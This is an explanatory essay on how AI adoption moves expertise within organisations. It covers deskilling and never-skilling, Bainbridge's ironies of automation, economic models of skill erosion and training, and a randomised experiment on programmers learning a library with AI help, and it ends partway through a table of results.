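# How AI Changes Who Holds Expertise in an Organisation, and How to Measure and Maintain It

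## Who knows what when an organisation adopts AI

Expertise is the knowledge that lets people do a piece of work, judge whether it has been done well, and improve how it is done. In most organisations, the people who do the work hold this knowledge. Much of it is tacit, meaning that they cannot fully put it into words and newcomers learn it by watching and practising. When an organisation hands part of the work to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the firm that builds the system tends to gain some of this knowledge, and staff who no longer practise the work may lose some of it. Patients, benefit claimants and others affected by the work may find that nobody they can reach knows why a decision went against them.

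The worry is about as old as office computing, and some of the clearest descriptions of it come from industrial control rooms and from government software that is not AI. These descriptions are still useful because the problem depends more on who gets to practise which skills than on how the software works.

### Three kinds of knowledge and three groups of people

Task skill is the ability to do the work, such as reading an X-ray or deciding a claim. System understanding is knowledge of how the AI system reaches its output, where it fails and how to change it. Knowledge of local circumstances is knowledge of the particular case, such as that a claimant's income stops every winter or that a patient never takes their tablets. Having one of these is weak evidence of having the others. For example, an engineer may understand a scoring model thoroughly but be unable to decide a claim.

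The people who might hold this knowledge fall into three groups. Designers build, supply and update the system, whether they work inside the organisation or for an outside firm. Operators work with the system, check its output or answer for its results. Affected people are those the system helps to make decisions about. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), a paper on who needs to understand a machine learning system, separates the person who enters data and reads the output from the person who makes the decision. It also adds examiners, who are involved only during an audit. In a small office, one caseworker often both runs the system and makes the decision, so one term is usually enough for both roles.

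In a hypothetical benefits office, thirty caseworkers decide claims for a housing allowance. They read each file, phone the claimant if something looks odd, and write down the reasons for their decision. The office then buys a system from a software firm, which has trained a statistical model on ten years of the caseworkers' decisions. The model gives each new claim a score from 0 to 100. The office pays every claim above 70 without anyone opening the file, and caseworkers decide the rest with the score printed at the top of the file.

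| Ability | Before adoption | Some years after |
|---|---|---|
| Decide a claim from the file alone | Every caseworker | Long-serving caseworkers, with less practice; recent recruits perhaps not at all |
| Know a claimant's circumstances | The claimant and the caseworker who phones | The claimant; a caseworker only where the score is low |
| Give the reasons for a refusal | The caseworker who refused | The software firm, in part; the caseworker can quote the score |
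| Change how the office decides | The managers, by issuing a new instruction | The software firm, if the office asks and the contract provides for it |
| Contest a refusal | The claimant, by arguing with the person who decided | The claimant, by objecting to a score that nobody in the office can explain |

None of this means that the decisions have become worse. The scores may well be right more often than the caseworkers were.

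The Dutch student-grants office went through a similar change decades before the current wave of AI. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced its move from paper files to near-complete automation. Officials originally knew most of their students, because the group changed little from year to year, and they sometimes rang a student or a dean to ask how the studies were going. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each decision, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms and the software did the rest. A person looked at an application only if the student formally objected.

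The software removed the old office's local prejudice along with its local knowledge. Officials had given women smaller grants on the ground that they could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford tuition. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research on comparable agencies, which found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly once expert systems (programs that apply coded rules to a case) fully supported them.

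The officials' discretion passed to the designers, who had to decide what vague terms in the law would mean in code. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) returned to the subject in *Automated Discretion*, with case studies of Dutch child benefit and income tax. Software made 77% of child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of 11 million annual tax returns. Civil servants handled the cases the software set aside.

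### Four steps to getting an error corrected

Every system of this kind will sometimes be wrong, so it matters whether anyone can challenge and change it. To do that, somebody has to notice the error, show that it is one, be heard, and get the decision or the system changed.

Suppose a woman who sells ice cream from a van applies to the invented office in September. The model treats her last three months of income as typical of the whole year and gives her a score of 22, and a caseworker refuses the claim. She notices the mistake at once, because she knows what she earns in January. An experienced caseworker might notice it too. But if the model had erred in her favour, she would have had little reason to complain, and the office would have depended entirely on its own staff to spot the error. People can also easily miss some errors because of how they are informed. In the Dutch child benefit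 system, the amount changes when a child turns six or twelve, and parents do not receive the underlying decision unless they ask for it.

Showing the error is harder, because a score of 22 comes with no reason she could contradict. She needs someone who can tell her that the model stretched a summer's takings over twelve months. Zouridis and colleagues found the decision rules in both of their cases virtually untraceable. Programmers had added to old applications for so many years that even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the process. Those applications followed written rules, and a model that has learned patterns from data is unlikely to be easier to read.

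A citizen who objects needs someone with the time and authority to take up her objection. The managers of two Dutch systems saw interference by citizens as a disruption and avoided it as far as possible. The agency that collects Dutch traffic fines at first left its telephone number off the penalty notice because it did not want the public to contact it.

Then the decision, or the system behind it, has to change. Under the old traffic-fine procedure, a driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing might get a lower fine from the prosecutor. By 2002, Bovens and Zouridis report, the law no longer allowed this and the agency had no means of doing it. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, staff who withdrew a coded decision could not delete it, only attach a note saying it was inaccurate. Such changes do happen, though. A Dutch administrative court rejected the way designers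 had translated the rules on students' travel expenses into code. But if the ice-cream seller wins her appeal and the model stays as it is, the next seasonal worker gets the same refusal.

An office that loses any one of the four steps loses the capacity to correct errors, because the steps work in series. If each step succeeded four times in five, given that the one before it had succeeded, the office would correct 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of its errors, or about 41%. If no one spotted the mistakes, it would correct none, even if it published all the model's code and ran an excellent appeals desk.

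However, one person doesn't need to hold all four. The claimant may notice an error, an advice worker may demonstrate it, a tribunal may hear the case, and the software firm may change the model. So the capacity can survive a loss of skill among the caseworkers if somebody else is in a position to do what they did.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Medical writers name three ways in which operators can end up without the skills they need. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) defines deskilling as the loss of skills already acquired, never-skilling as the failure to develop essential competencies, and mis-skilling as the reinforcement of incorrect behaviour through AI errors or bias. *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin and Topol, 2025) uses the three terms in much the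 same way. The review *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) uses a different term, "upskilling inhibition", for what happens when AI keeps supplying the answers and trainees miss the hard cases they would have learned from.

In the benefits office, a caseworker with fifteen years' experience who can no longer work through a difficult file has been deskilled. A recruit who has never decided a claim without the system's score is at risk of never-skilling. A caseworker who has watched the system mark down a hundred seasonal traders, and has wrongly concluded that seasonal traders do not qualify, has been mis-skilled. Mis-skilling causes the most difficulty for anyone relying on human review, because the reviewer will confirm the system's error.

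*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) argues that career stage does not determine whether someone loses a skill (deskilling) or never acquires it (never-skilling). Mis-skilling can also happen at any point in a career. A senior doctor may meet a disease for the first time, let the AI name it, and never form the mental picture needed to recognise it next time. People probably seek the most help with such unfamiliar cases, though Greengrass presents this as a proposition that still needs testing.

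The conditions are hard to tell apart in practice, because a person who has forgotten a skill and a person who never had it can get the same bad mark on a test taken without AI. Greengrass predicts that the first will relearn faster, but this prediction has not been directly tested either. The difference matters to an organisation because the first person needs a refresher and the second needs training from the beginning.

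The evidence behind the three terms is uneven. Researchers have looked for deskilling in working doctors, most prominently in colonoscopy. Writing in *AI In Dental Education*, Quinn (2026) summarises a 2026 *Nature Medicine* article by Ke and colleagues and reports that the case for never-skilling rests mainly on theories of learning, with some early signals from outside medicine. Quinn and Ke and colleagues all attribute the harm to giving students answers at the stage when they should be building their own reasoning, rather than to AI itself.

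"Deskilling" also has an older meaning, which causes confusion. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) applies the word to jobs, and says a system deskills a job when the work left for humans requires less skill than the original job did. A job can change this way overnight, while the person doing it still has all the skills they had the day before. From here on, "deskilling" means a person's loss of skill.

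### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why operators lose skill and why the loss matters most when the machine fails. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied how people run industrial processes, describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove that operator from the plant by automating everything possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection, and with the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

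Operators need skill to take over a process, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator can change the level of a process in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may have become a novice again. Operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

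Knowledge also depends on practice. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not replace. The early automated plants ran well partly because the people monitoring them had once controlled them by hand. Bainbridge pointed out that later generations would lack that experience, a problem that came to be called "never-skilling" some forty years later.

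Monitoring is also difficult. Laboratory studies of vigilance showed that even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. The organisation also asks the operator to check a computer that it installed because the computer does the job better. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a human can, the operator cannot follow its decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The most reliable systems, which need a human least often, may therefore need the most spending on training.

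The argument about speed applies poorly to an office, because a caseworker can take a day over a file, and Bainbridge herself concluded that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But the argument about practice applies rather well. In the invented office, the high-scoring claims, which are mostly the simple ones, never reach a caseworker. Caseworkers see the claims from seasonal traders, people partway through a divorce and people with two addresses. Recruits meet these cases without having handled the hundreds of ordinary files from which their older colleagues learned what a normal claim looks like.

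Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own and sometimes stop to ask for approval. They argue that users get so many requests that they stop reading them closely, and that extended use weakens the critical thinking needed for supervision. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, some of them small or based on self-reports. They make a reasoned case that the irony applies to agents but do not measure the size of the effect.

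### When the movement of knowledge does good, or does no harm

But a system that has learned from an organisation's best people can also pass on what they know to its worst performers. Crowston and Bolici describe a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,179 customer-support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant that followed their chats and suggested relevant documents. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour. Novices and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced gained very little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant spread the practices of the better agents to the others.

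Crowston and Bolici classify this result as deskilling, since a worker no longer has to be as skilled to perform well. A new agent who can suddenly solve a customer's problem might reasonably disagree. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of the word and partly about whether the novices learned what the experts knew or only relied on the assistant for it. The productivity figures cover agents using the assistant, so answering the second question would require measuring the novices' performance without it.

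Automation can also favour experienced workers or expand a job. In a study of people who assign billing codes to medical records, those with more experience of the task gained more from an AI system because they could judge its suggestions faster. In a paper mill that the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff studied in the 1980s, automation gave production workers control over more of the process, and they took on some of their managers' functions.

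Some skills are not worth keeping. Bainbridge argues that where shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically, so nobody needs the skill of rescuing it by hand. Greengrass sees no loss when AI removes duplicated information or needless paperwork from a doctor's day, but warns that some burdens only look needless. Sorting through a mass of information and deciding what deserves attention is tiresome, but the doctor will need that skill when the AI is unavailable.

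An organisation therefore has to ask what each skill was for. People may need the skill to take over when the AI fails or meets a case it cannot handle. One accounting firm discovered this need only after it had given up its software. People may also need the skill to check the AI's work. The caseworkers in the benefits office can safely forget how to calculate an allowance by hand from a printed table of rates, since any calculator will expose a mistake. But they still need to know that three months of good earnings do not mean a good year. If they lose that knowledge, the office will rely on claimants such as the ice-cream seller to point out wrong scores.

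## Economic models of how AI use changes skill and training

The managers of the benefits office could know that caseworkers who rely on the score will lose skill, and still buy the system, because decisions get faster this year while the loss of skill builds up over the next ten. Economists have recently built several models of this trade-off to work out when it is sensible to accept, who bears the loss and what happens to recruits. The models contain very little data, but they show which facts the answers depend on, and an organisation could find out some of those facts for itself.

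### Output rises first and skill fades later

The simplest model comes from Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*. One worker does one kind of task, and somebody, who may be the worker or a manager, decides what share of it to do with AI. Call that share u, and call the worker's skill S, measured as what the worker would produce with the AI switched off. Then:

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

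The first term is the work the person still does alone. In the second term, α is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, and β is how much its contribution depends on the user's judgment. Drafting reports from a template has a high α and a low β, because a senior partner gets little more out of the tool than a first-year associate. Client strategy has a low α and a high β. γ reduces the value of each additional unit of delegation, since people delegate the easiest tasks first.

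Skill moves according to a second equation:

yearly change in skill = κ(1 − u)(maximum skill − S) − κuS

Skill rises towards the worker's maximum with practice and fades towards zero with delegation, both at a speed set by κ. A worker who delegates half the job to AI eventually settles at half their maximum skill. The last parameter, the discount rate δ, measures how much less the decision-maker values output next year than output now.

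For example, a tool with β = 1 gives a novice and a veteran the same net benefit. Suppose maximum skill and γ are 1, κ is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, and a worker starts fully skilled, producing 1 a year without AI. Delegating a little work reduces future skill, and the discounted loss is κ/(κ + δ) = 0.75 per unit of use, so nobody adopts the tool unless α is above 0.75. Long-run output exceeds the worker's original level only if α is above (κ + 2δ)/(κ + δ) = 1.25. Between those two values, adoption raises output at first but eventually leaves the worker less productive than before.

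At α = 1, the best choice of u is (1 − 0.75)/2 = 0.125. Output jumps from 1 to about 1.11 on the day of adoption. Skill then drifts down to 0.875, and output falls below its old level after about seven years and settles near 0.98.

A worker who discounts at 10% a year would still choose to use AI. The seven years of gains outweigh the small shortfall that follows, and the discounted total is about 1.6% higher than without AI. Caosun and Aral call the end point "steady-state loss". Warning the worker about skill erosion would not change the choice, because the calculation already includes that erosion.

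### When a manager chooses and the worker bears the cost

The "augmentation trap" in the title covers only deployments that leave the worker worse off over a whole career, at the worker's own discount rate, than if the AI had never arrived. Workers who choose their own level of AI use, u, can't fall into it, because they could always have set u to zero.

A manager who expects to move on in three years might discount at about 33% a year. In the example above, that manager would set u at 0.26 instead of 0.125. Output would jump to 1.19, which would look good at the next review, but eventually fall to 0.93. For the worker, who still discounts at 10%, the whole path would be worth about 0.3% less than having no AI, which is only just inside the trap. A manager who cared only about today's output would set u at 0.5, which would leave the worker 12.5% worse off.

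Workers may also value their skill for reasons that the firm ignores. Being able to code unaided helps a software engineer in a city with many employers get their next job, and Caosun and Aral expect such an engineer to resist a workflow that erodes this ability. An engineer in a company town has less reason to object and less power to do so. Because the firm ignores this private value when it chooses u, the worker can end up in the trap even if the manager is as patient as the worker.

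### How novices and experts can drift apart

The model has so far assumed that the tool helps everyone equally. If β is above 1, skilled people gain more from AI and use it more. Overuse then corrects itself, because an expert who loses skill gets less out of the tool, uses it less and regains the skill.

If β is below 1, the AI partly replaces skill, so the least skilled workers gain the most from it and use it the most. They then practise less, lose skill, and have even more reason to use it. When this feedback is strong enough, the workforce splits into two groups. In one example, Caosun and Aral set maximum skill at 5 and find a dividing line at about 1.67. Workers who start above the line, at 1.8 for instance, use little or no AI and reach 5. Those who start below it, at 1.6 for instance, end up delegating everything and their skill falls to zero. An impatient manager raises the line,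 so a worker who would have become an expert can end up completely dependent on AI.

The customer-support agents studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues look like a case of β below 1, since novices gained far more than experienced agents. But they won't necessarily split in this way, because Caosun and Aral assume that using AI always reduces learning. That assumption has some support, for instance from Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment, in which the people who delegated the coding learned least. But if the support assistant taught novices what the best agents knew, using it would move them above the line. Caosun and Aral accept that their results do not cover tools that build skill. Whether the split happens depends on whether the AI tool teaches its users, which can't be determined from the model.

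### Why a firm pays for a human fallback

In Caosun and Aral's model, the AI never breaks down, so nobody needs the lost skill in an emergency. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) adds breakdowns, during which the worker does the job alone with whatever skill is left. It also separates improvements in the AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from improvements in its reliability (how often it works).

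In the meantime, the firm decides how much to involve the worker, through hands-on work, review or escalated cases. These workers do the job worse than the AI does when the AI is working, so involving them lowers current output, and a firm would do it only as an investment.

Skill erodes in this model when the AI works and the worker stands by. It grows when the worker is involved and the AI works most of the time but occasionally fails, because the worker needs both something to learn from and some practice alone. The share of the work that must pass through the worker just to keep skill level is:

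erosion rate / (erosion rate + learning rate × probability of failure)

Singh and colleagues use an erosion rate of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.5 in some of their illustrations. With those values, a worker has to be involved in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. The worker has to be more involved as the AI becomes more reliable, which is an example of Bainbridge's irony.

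The firm also has less reason to pay for workers' skill. If workers cannot leave, the firm picks a target skill level for the next period and involves each worker just enough to reach it. The target depends on how often the firm expects the AI to fail, but not on the AI's future capability, because the worker's skill matters only when the AI fails. In one of the paper's illustrations, where the AI's skill level is 0.5 today, the target is about 0.25 if the firm expects a failure rate of 35%. It drops to zero once the expected failure rate falls to about 10%.

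The firm involves its least skilled workers most. They have the most room to improve, and because wages in the model rise faster than skill, raising a low-skilled worker's skill adds little to the wage bill. The firm wants people good enough to take over and has no reason to make anyone an expert.

### What changes when workers can leave

Now suppose two identical firms pay the same wage for the same skill, as employers with salary bands roughly do. Workers choose between them partly based on which job will teach them more. A firm can then attract people by keeping them involved in the work, even if it doesn't need a fallback.

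This motive can shift the firm's attention from its weakest workers to the strongest of those still below the AI's level, which Singh and colleagues call the engagement reversal. Involving a worker who is nearly as good as the AI reduces output only slightly, and a little extra skill is worth most to someone who already has a lot of it. A more capable AI now also raises involvement, because it leaves workers more to learn. Greater reliability can raise or lower involvement, and in Singh and colleagues' example involvement is highest when the AI works about half the time.

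Worker mobility reduces training if workers respond only weakly to the prospect of learning, because firms risk losing the workers they train. One firm can also free-ride on the other's training. In one example, the firm that trains earns 7.465 per worker, while the firm that doesn't earns 7.732 because it later hires workers its rival trained. The AI in that example fails 72% of the time in the first period, so the example shows that free-riding is possible but is weak evidence of how common it would be.

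Singh and colleagues also assume that workers at or above the AI's level keep their skill however little they practise. This assumption is hard to reconcile with Bainbridge's experienced operator who has become a novice again, or with the colonoscopy results that the paper cites as evidence that experienced doctors lose skill. If experts lose skill too, a firm that concentrates on its weakest staff may be neglecting the people it would call in a crisis.

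### Adoption that is hard to reverse

In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who stops using AI regains half of the lost skill in about 2.3 years. This is reassuring only if workers decide to stop. Two models from late 2026 address whether they would do so voluntarily. In both, each person works either alone or with AI and tends to copy others who are doing better. People gain skill when they work alone and lose it when they use AI.

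*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population of experts who can work alone or with AI. It sets the value of a full expert's unaided work at 1, and the experts adopt AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than that. Once everyone has switched, a person who returns to working alone starts with almost no skill and does badly for some time. Others will follow only if this person continues long enough to become good again. With one set of values, the population returns to unaided work only when the value of AI-assisted work has fallen below 0.32. A temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices, can therefore leave everybody relying on AI after the advantage has gone.

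In Lambiotte's model, doubling the speed of relearning moves the point of return from 0.32 to 0.49, while the speed of forgetting does not affect it. So an organisation that wants to keep the option of leaving a supplier might gain more from a quick retraining course than from slowing the loss of skill.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) includes a crowding effect that works against lock-in. As more people use similar AI tools, their work becomes more alike and each piece is worth less. The model has two stable outcomes, one with little AI use and high skill and one with heavy AI use and low skill, only if the loss of skill outweighs this crowding. In the paper's main example, adoption jumps when the benefit of AI reaches 0.925 and doesn't fall back until the benefit drops to 0.325. More varied AI output weakens the crowding,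 which makes adoption harder to reverse. The population can also split into skilled people who work independently and users who depend on AI. When people seldom change how they work, these groups grow further apart, although lock-in is weaker.

Crowding matters for novelists and designers, but it probably has little effect in a benefits office, where nobody wants an original decision. That office would therefore lack the only check in the model. But the people in both models copy whoever is doing well without considering whether they have the skill to do the same. An organisation that planned its retraining wouldn't behave like this and could probably recover more easily than the models suggest.

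*The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) finds that the data AI systems learn from is another source of lock-in. Workers add new information to this shared dataset when they make decisions themselves, but decisions they delegate to AI mostly repeat what the dataset already contains. Because no individual bears this harm, people use AI more than is best for them collectively. Heavy users then lose so much skill that rebuilding it would take longer than the rest of their careers.

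Cai compares the market outcome with what a planner who weighed everyone's interests would choose. If all recruits start at the bottom of the skill range, the planner cuts average AI use from 0.88 to 0.39, on a scale where 1 is full delegation. This raises lifetime welfare by 11.8% in the long run, but by only about 0.3% after counting the losses while people relearn their jobs. That is a small gain on which to base a policy, and it depends on the assumption that AI needs new human decisions to improve. Cai accepts that the argument is weaker where results can be checked objectively, as in formal mathematics, and stronger for work such as legal analysis, where feedback is late and often subjective.

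Gerlach and Lange made the related conceptual argument in February 2026 that repeatedly using and repairing a model gradually reduces the knowledge needed to repair it. The benefits office shows how this could happen. Its first model learned from ten years of decisions that caseworkers made without a score. When the software firm retrains it, the newer decisions it learns from will have been made by people who saw the old model's score, or made automatically. If the model has been wrong about seasonal traders, the new data will repeat the error, and fewer people will be able to point it out.

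### How juniors pay for their training

Caseworkers retire, so somebody has to train their successors as well as maintain the skill of those now working. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in the 1960s that firms have a reason not to provide such training, since a firm that teaches a generally useful skill may lose the worker to a rival.

In many professions, juniors cover the cost of their training by doing dull work. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, so the associate brings in money while learning. AI can now do a growing share of that review.

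*Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) models the most profitable way for a firm to exchange training for a novice's labour, without considering AI. The firm first teaches the novice, for free, enough to produce about 37% (1/e) of the efficient output. The novice then earns the remaining knowledge gradually by working.

A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose a graduate produces 1 a year for ever, everyone discounts at a rate r, and the trainee works unpaid for T years. The trainee can leave at any time and earn a living from what they already know. To keep them, the firm must hold their yearly output at time t down to e^(−r(T − t)), because above that level they would gain more by leaving than by waiting to graduate. The firm collects this output throughout the apprenticeship, and its discounted total is T × e^(−rT). This total is largest when T = 1/r,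 in which case the trainee's yearly output starts at 1/e. At a discount rate of 10%, the apprenticeship lasts ten years, and the firm prolongs it only to collect more unpaid labour.

AI raises the minimum skill a trainee needs to be useful. Someone who can only do what the AI does at almost no cost has nothing to offer in exchange for training. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) measures this effect with an "expertise leverage ratio", defined in the newest version as the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If the ratio is above *e*, the career is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI, and the length of training stays fixed. If it is below *e*, the senior has less knowledge left to offer in exchange for the trainee's work, so training gets shorter, and further advances in AI threaten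 the whole career path.

In the simplified calculation, if a graduate's own output stays the same and the ratio is 2, training shrinks from ten years to about seven, and the firm earns only 6% less from it. At a ratio of 1.25, training lasts a little over two years and the firm earns about half as much. At a ratio of 1, the firm has nothing left to sell. A ratio slightly below e therefore reduces the firm's earnings only a little, but a firm with fixed costs of taking on trainees will stop hiring them well before the ratio reaches 1.

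AI can also make graduates more productive, which pushes the ratio up again. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling. He suggests that universities could start people above the floor by teaching them general principles for directing AI and judging its output. Trainees could also agree to work for lower pay after they qualify, or the state could subsidise them, though both options are costly.

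To find out whether its ratio is above or below e, a firm would first have to choose how to define the ratio. An earlier abstract by Garicano and Rayo divided the graduate's AI-assisted value by what the AI produces on its own, and Kellogg Insight describes the ratio in the same way. The newest version divides by the output of a novice who barely outperforms the AI. A firm can measure the AI's output by running it unattended, but it would need to find or train such a novice to measure the novice's output.

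### Who learns from whom

Novices may learn less even if they keep their jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. In the model, expertise is tacit, and each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they work beside. An expert needs several novices to produce anything, and the best experts attract them most easily.

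If there are 100 novices and 100 experts, and each expert needs five novices, only the best 20 experts can operate, and they train the whole next generation. If automation takes over one of the five jobs, each expert needs only four novices, so 25 experts can operate. Output rises because machines do part of the work better and five more experts are producing. All 100 novices still have jobs, but 20 of them now work for the experts ranked 21st to 25th and will later pass on what they learned from them. In Ide's model, this permanently slows growth, and the loss can outweigh the initial gain.

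The novices who were moved would be willing to pay the top experts to take them back, but they have no money. They can't borrow against their knowledge because a bank could not verify or repossess it, and their wages can't fall below zero. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable.

Automation could instead spread the best experts' knowledge faster, if it saves them enough supervision time to take on more projects and more novices than before. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, since junior workers have done worse in occupations exposed to it. But he notes that direct evidence on where those workers went instead is scarce.

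The premise that people learn from those they sit near has better support. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of a large company that closed and reopened offices. Younger engineers there received more feedback and later wrote better code when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues. A count of entry-level vacancies would not show whether recruits had lost this contact, so an organisation would have to record who they work with.

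### The argument that losing the skill is efficient

If the AI almost never fails, paying to maintain a skill may be wasteful. The models support this view more than their titles suggest. In Caosun and Aral's example, any tool with an α above 1.25 permanently raises output even as the worker's skill falls. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm with captive workers stops investing in them once failures become rare enough. In Cai's model, even a planner who considers everyone's interests leaves a group of low-skilled workers fully dependent on AI, because they would not have time to recover. Keeping people alert also becomes more expensive as the AI improves, a problem known as the human-AI contracting paradox.

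Suppose the AI fails on 1% of cases, and a worker in good practice would get 80% of those right, while a rusty one would get 40%. Keeping the worker in practice then rescues four cases in every thousand, so it is worth at most 0.4% of output. If every case matters equally, AI failures this rare clearly don't justify keeping the worker in practice.

In Singh and colleagues' model, every case matters equally because a task completed during a failure earns the same revenue as any other. If a botched case does fifty times as much harm as an ordinary case does good, the four rescued cases are worth two hundred ordinary ones, and it would make sense to sacrifice up to a fifth of output for practice. The efficiency argument therefore requires an estimate of how much harm failures do as well as how often they happen. That estimate will be very different for a hospital and for a firm that sends marketing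 emails.

The argument also depends on failures being visible. In Singh and colleagues' model, the firm always knows when the AI is off and a person has to take over. In the benefits office, the ice-cream seller's score of 22 looked like any other, and only someone who knew the work could see that it was wrong. As caseworkers lose that knowledge, they will report fewer errors, and managers may conclude that the system has become more reliable and that they need less human skill. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Caosun and Aral model this, and it is probably the most important thing they leave out for judging whether anyone can still challenge the system.

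Judging whether a level of AI use is efficient requires counting its effects on everyone. Caosun and Aral's worker avoids the trap when the person who chooses the level of AI use also bears the consequences. In the other models, some of the harm falls on outsiders, such as a novice who gets a worse mentor or later users of a dataset that has stopped improving. None of the models includes the claimant who depends on the firm's skill. A firm may be right that a skill no longer pays for itself, even when the people who depended on that skill lose more than the firm gains.

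### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Caosun and Aral assume that learning and forgetting happen at the same speed, κ, and that the quality of the AI stays fixed. They also track only one skill. Reworking the example with α = 1 shows how much the first two assumptions matter.

| Version of the example | Share of work done with AI | Long-run skill | Long-run output |
|---|---|---|---|
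| No AI | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| As above | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.98 |
| Forgetting a third as fast as learning | 0.31 | 0.87 | 1.08 |
| Learning and forgetting both fast (half-life of three months) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| AI improves to α = 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1.05 |

Caosun and Aral write that their qualitative results hold with unequal speeds, and adoption can still lower long-run output when forgetting is slow. But it now does so only for an α between 0.25 and about 0.43, and the tool in the example lies well outside that range. The worker loses about as much skill as before, yet output ends up 8% higher than without AI. A loss of output is therefore possible without equal speeds, but whether a particular tool causes one depends partly on the speeds.

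The absolute speed of skill change matters just as much. At a κ of 0.3, skill takes 2.3 years to cover half the distance to its new level, but Frigerio and colleagues cite earlier work on disuse that implies half-lives of weeks to months for cognitive skills. With a half-life of three months, the range of harmful tools shrinks to between 0.97 and 1.03, because the damage follows adoption so soon that even an impatient manager takes it into account. Slow erosion is more dangerous in this model because the damage comes years after the benefits.

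Better AI raises long-run output but makes outages more damaging. If α rises from 1 to 1.5, long-run output moves from slightly below the old level to 5% above it, but skill drops to 0.625. When the system goes down, output falls by about 40%, compared with about 11% for the weaker tool. An organisation that tracked only its output would see steady improvement while skill declined.

Models that track only one skill miss gains and losses in others. A programmer who delegates routine coding may get better at designing systems or spotting bad AI output, and Caosun and Aral accept that such gains could leave the worker better off even where their model shows a loss. Cai relaxes a related assumption by letting moderate AI use speed up learning, and finds that the trap remains as long as full delegation slows learning.

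An organisation cannot work out its own κ or β from these models, and Caosun and Aral say there is no practical test yet for whether a given deployment has crossed the threshold. They suggest that a firm could randomise how intensively its staff use AI and measure how well they perform without it, at the start and every six months afterwards.

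## Controlled experiments on what people learn when AI helps

Researchers have run short trials like the one Caosun and Aral propose, mostly on programmers and school pupils. They assign people at random to work with or without an AI tool, because people who choose to rely on AI may already be weaker, busier or less interested than those who don't.

### Learning an unfamiliar programming library

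Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year. None knew Trio, a library, or package of ready-made code, for writing programs that do several things at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with it. According to the trade site PPC Land, one was a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run.

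Half of the engineers had an AI assistant that could read their code and produce a correct solution on request. The other half had no assistant, but everyone could search the web and read instructions (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). The experiment therefore compared AI assistance with ordinary self-teaching.

Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. If the assistant made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance in only about one trial in a hundred. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose an error in code. This weakness matters because finding and diagnosing errors is most of the work of supervising AI-written code.

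The engineers knew that a quiz would follow, but Shen and Tamkin also encouraged them to work as fast as they could. Those without AI made more mistakes, and their mistakes with Trio involved topics on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin think these engineers learned to debug by fixing their own mistakes. The study did not test this explanation, but it fits Bainbridge's point about learning by doing.

The AI group finished in about 23 minutes rather than 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic, the AI company where the study was done, expects larger time savings on repetitive or familiar work. But the engineers in this study were using a new library for the first time, and those with AI learned a good deal less while saving almost no time.

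Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| Way of working | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, ended by delegating everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
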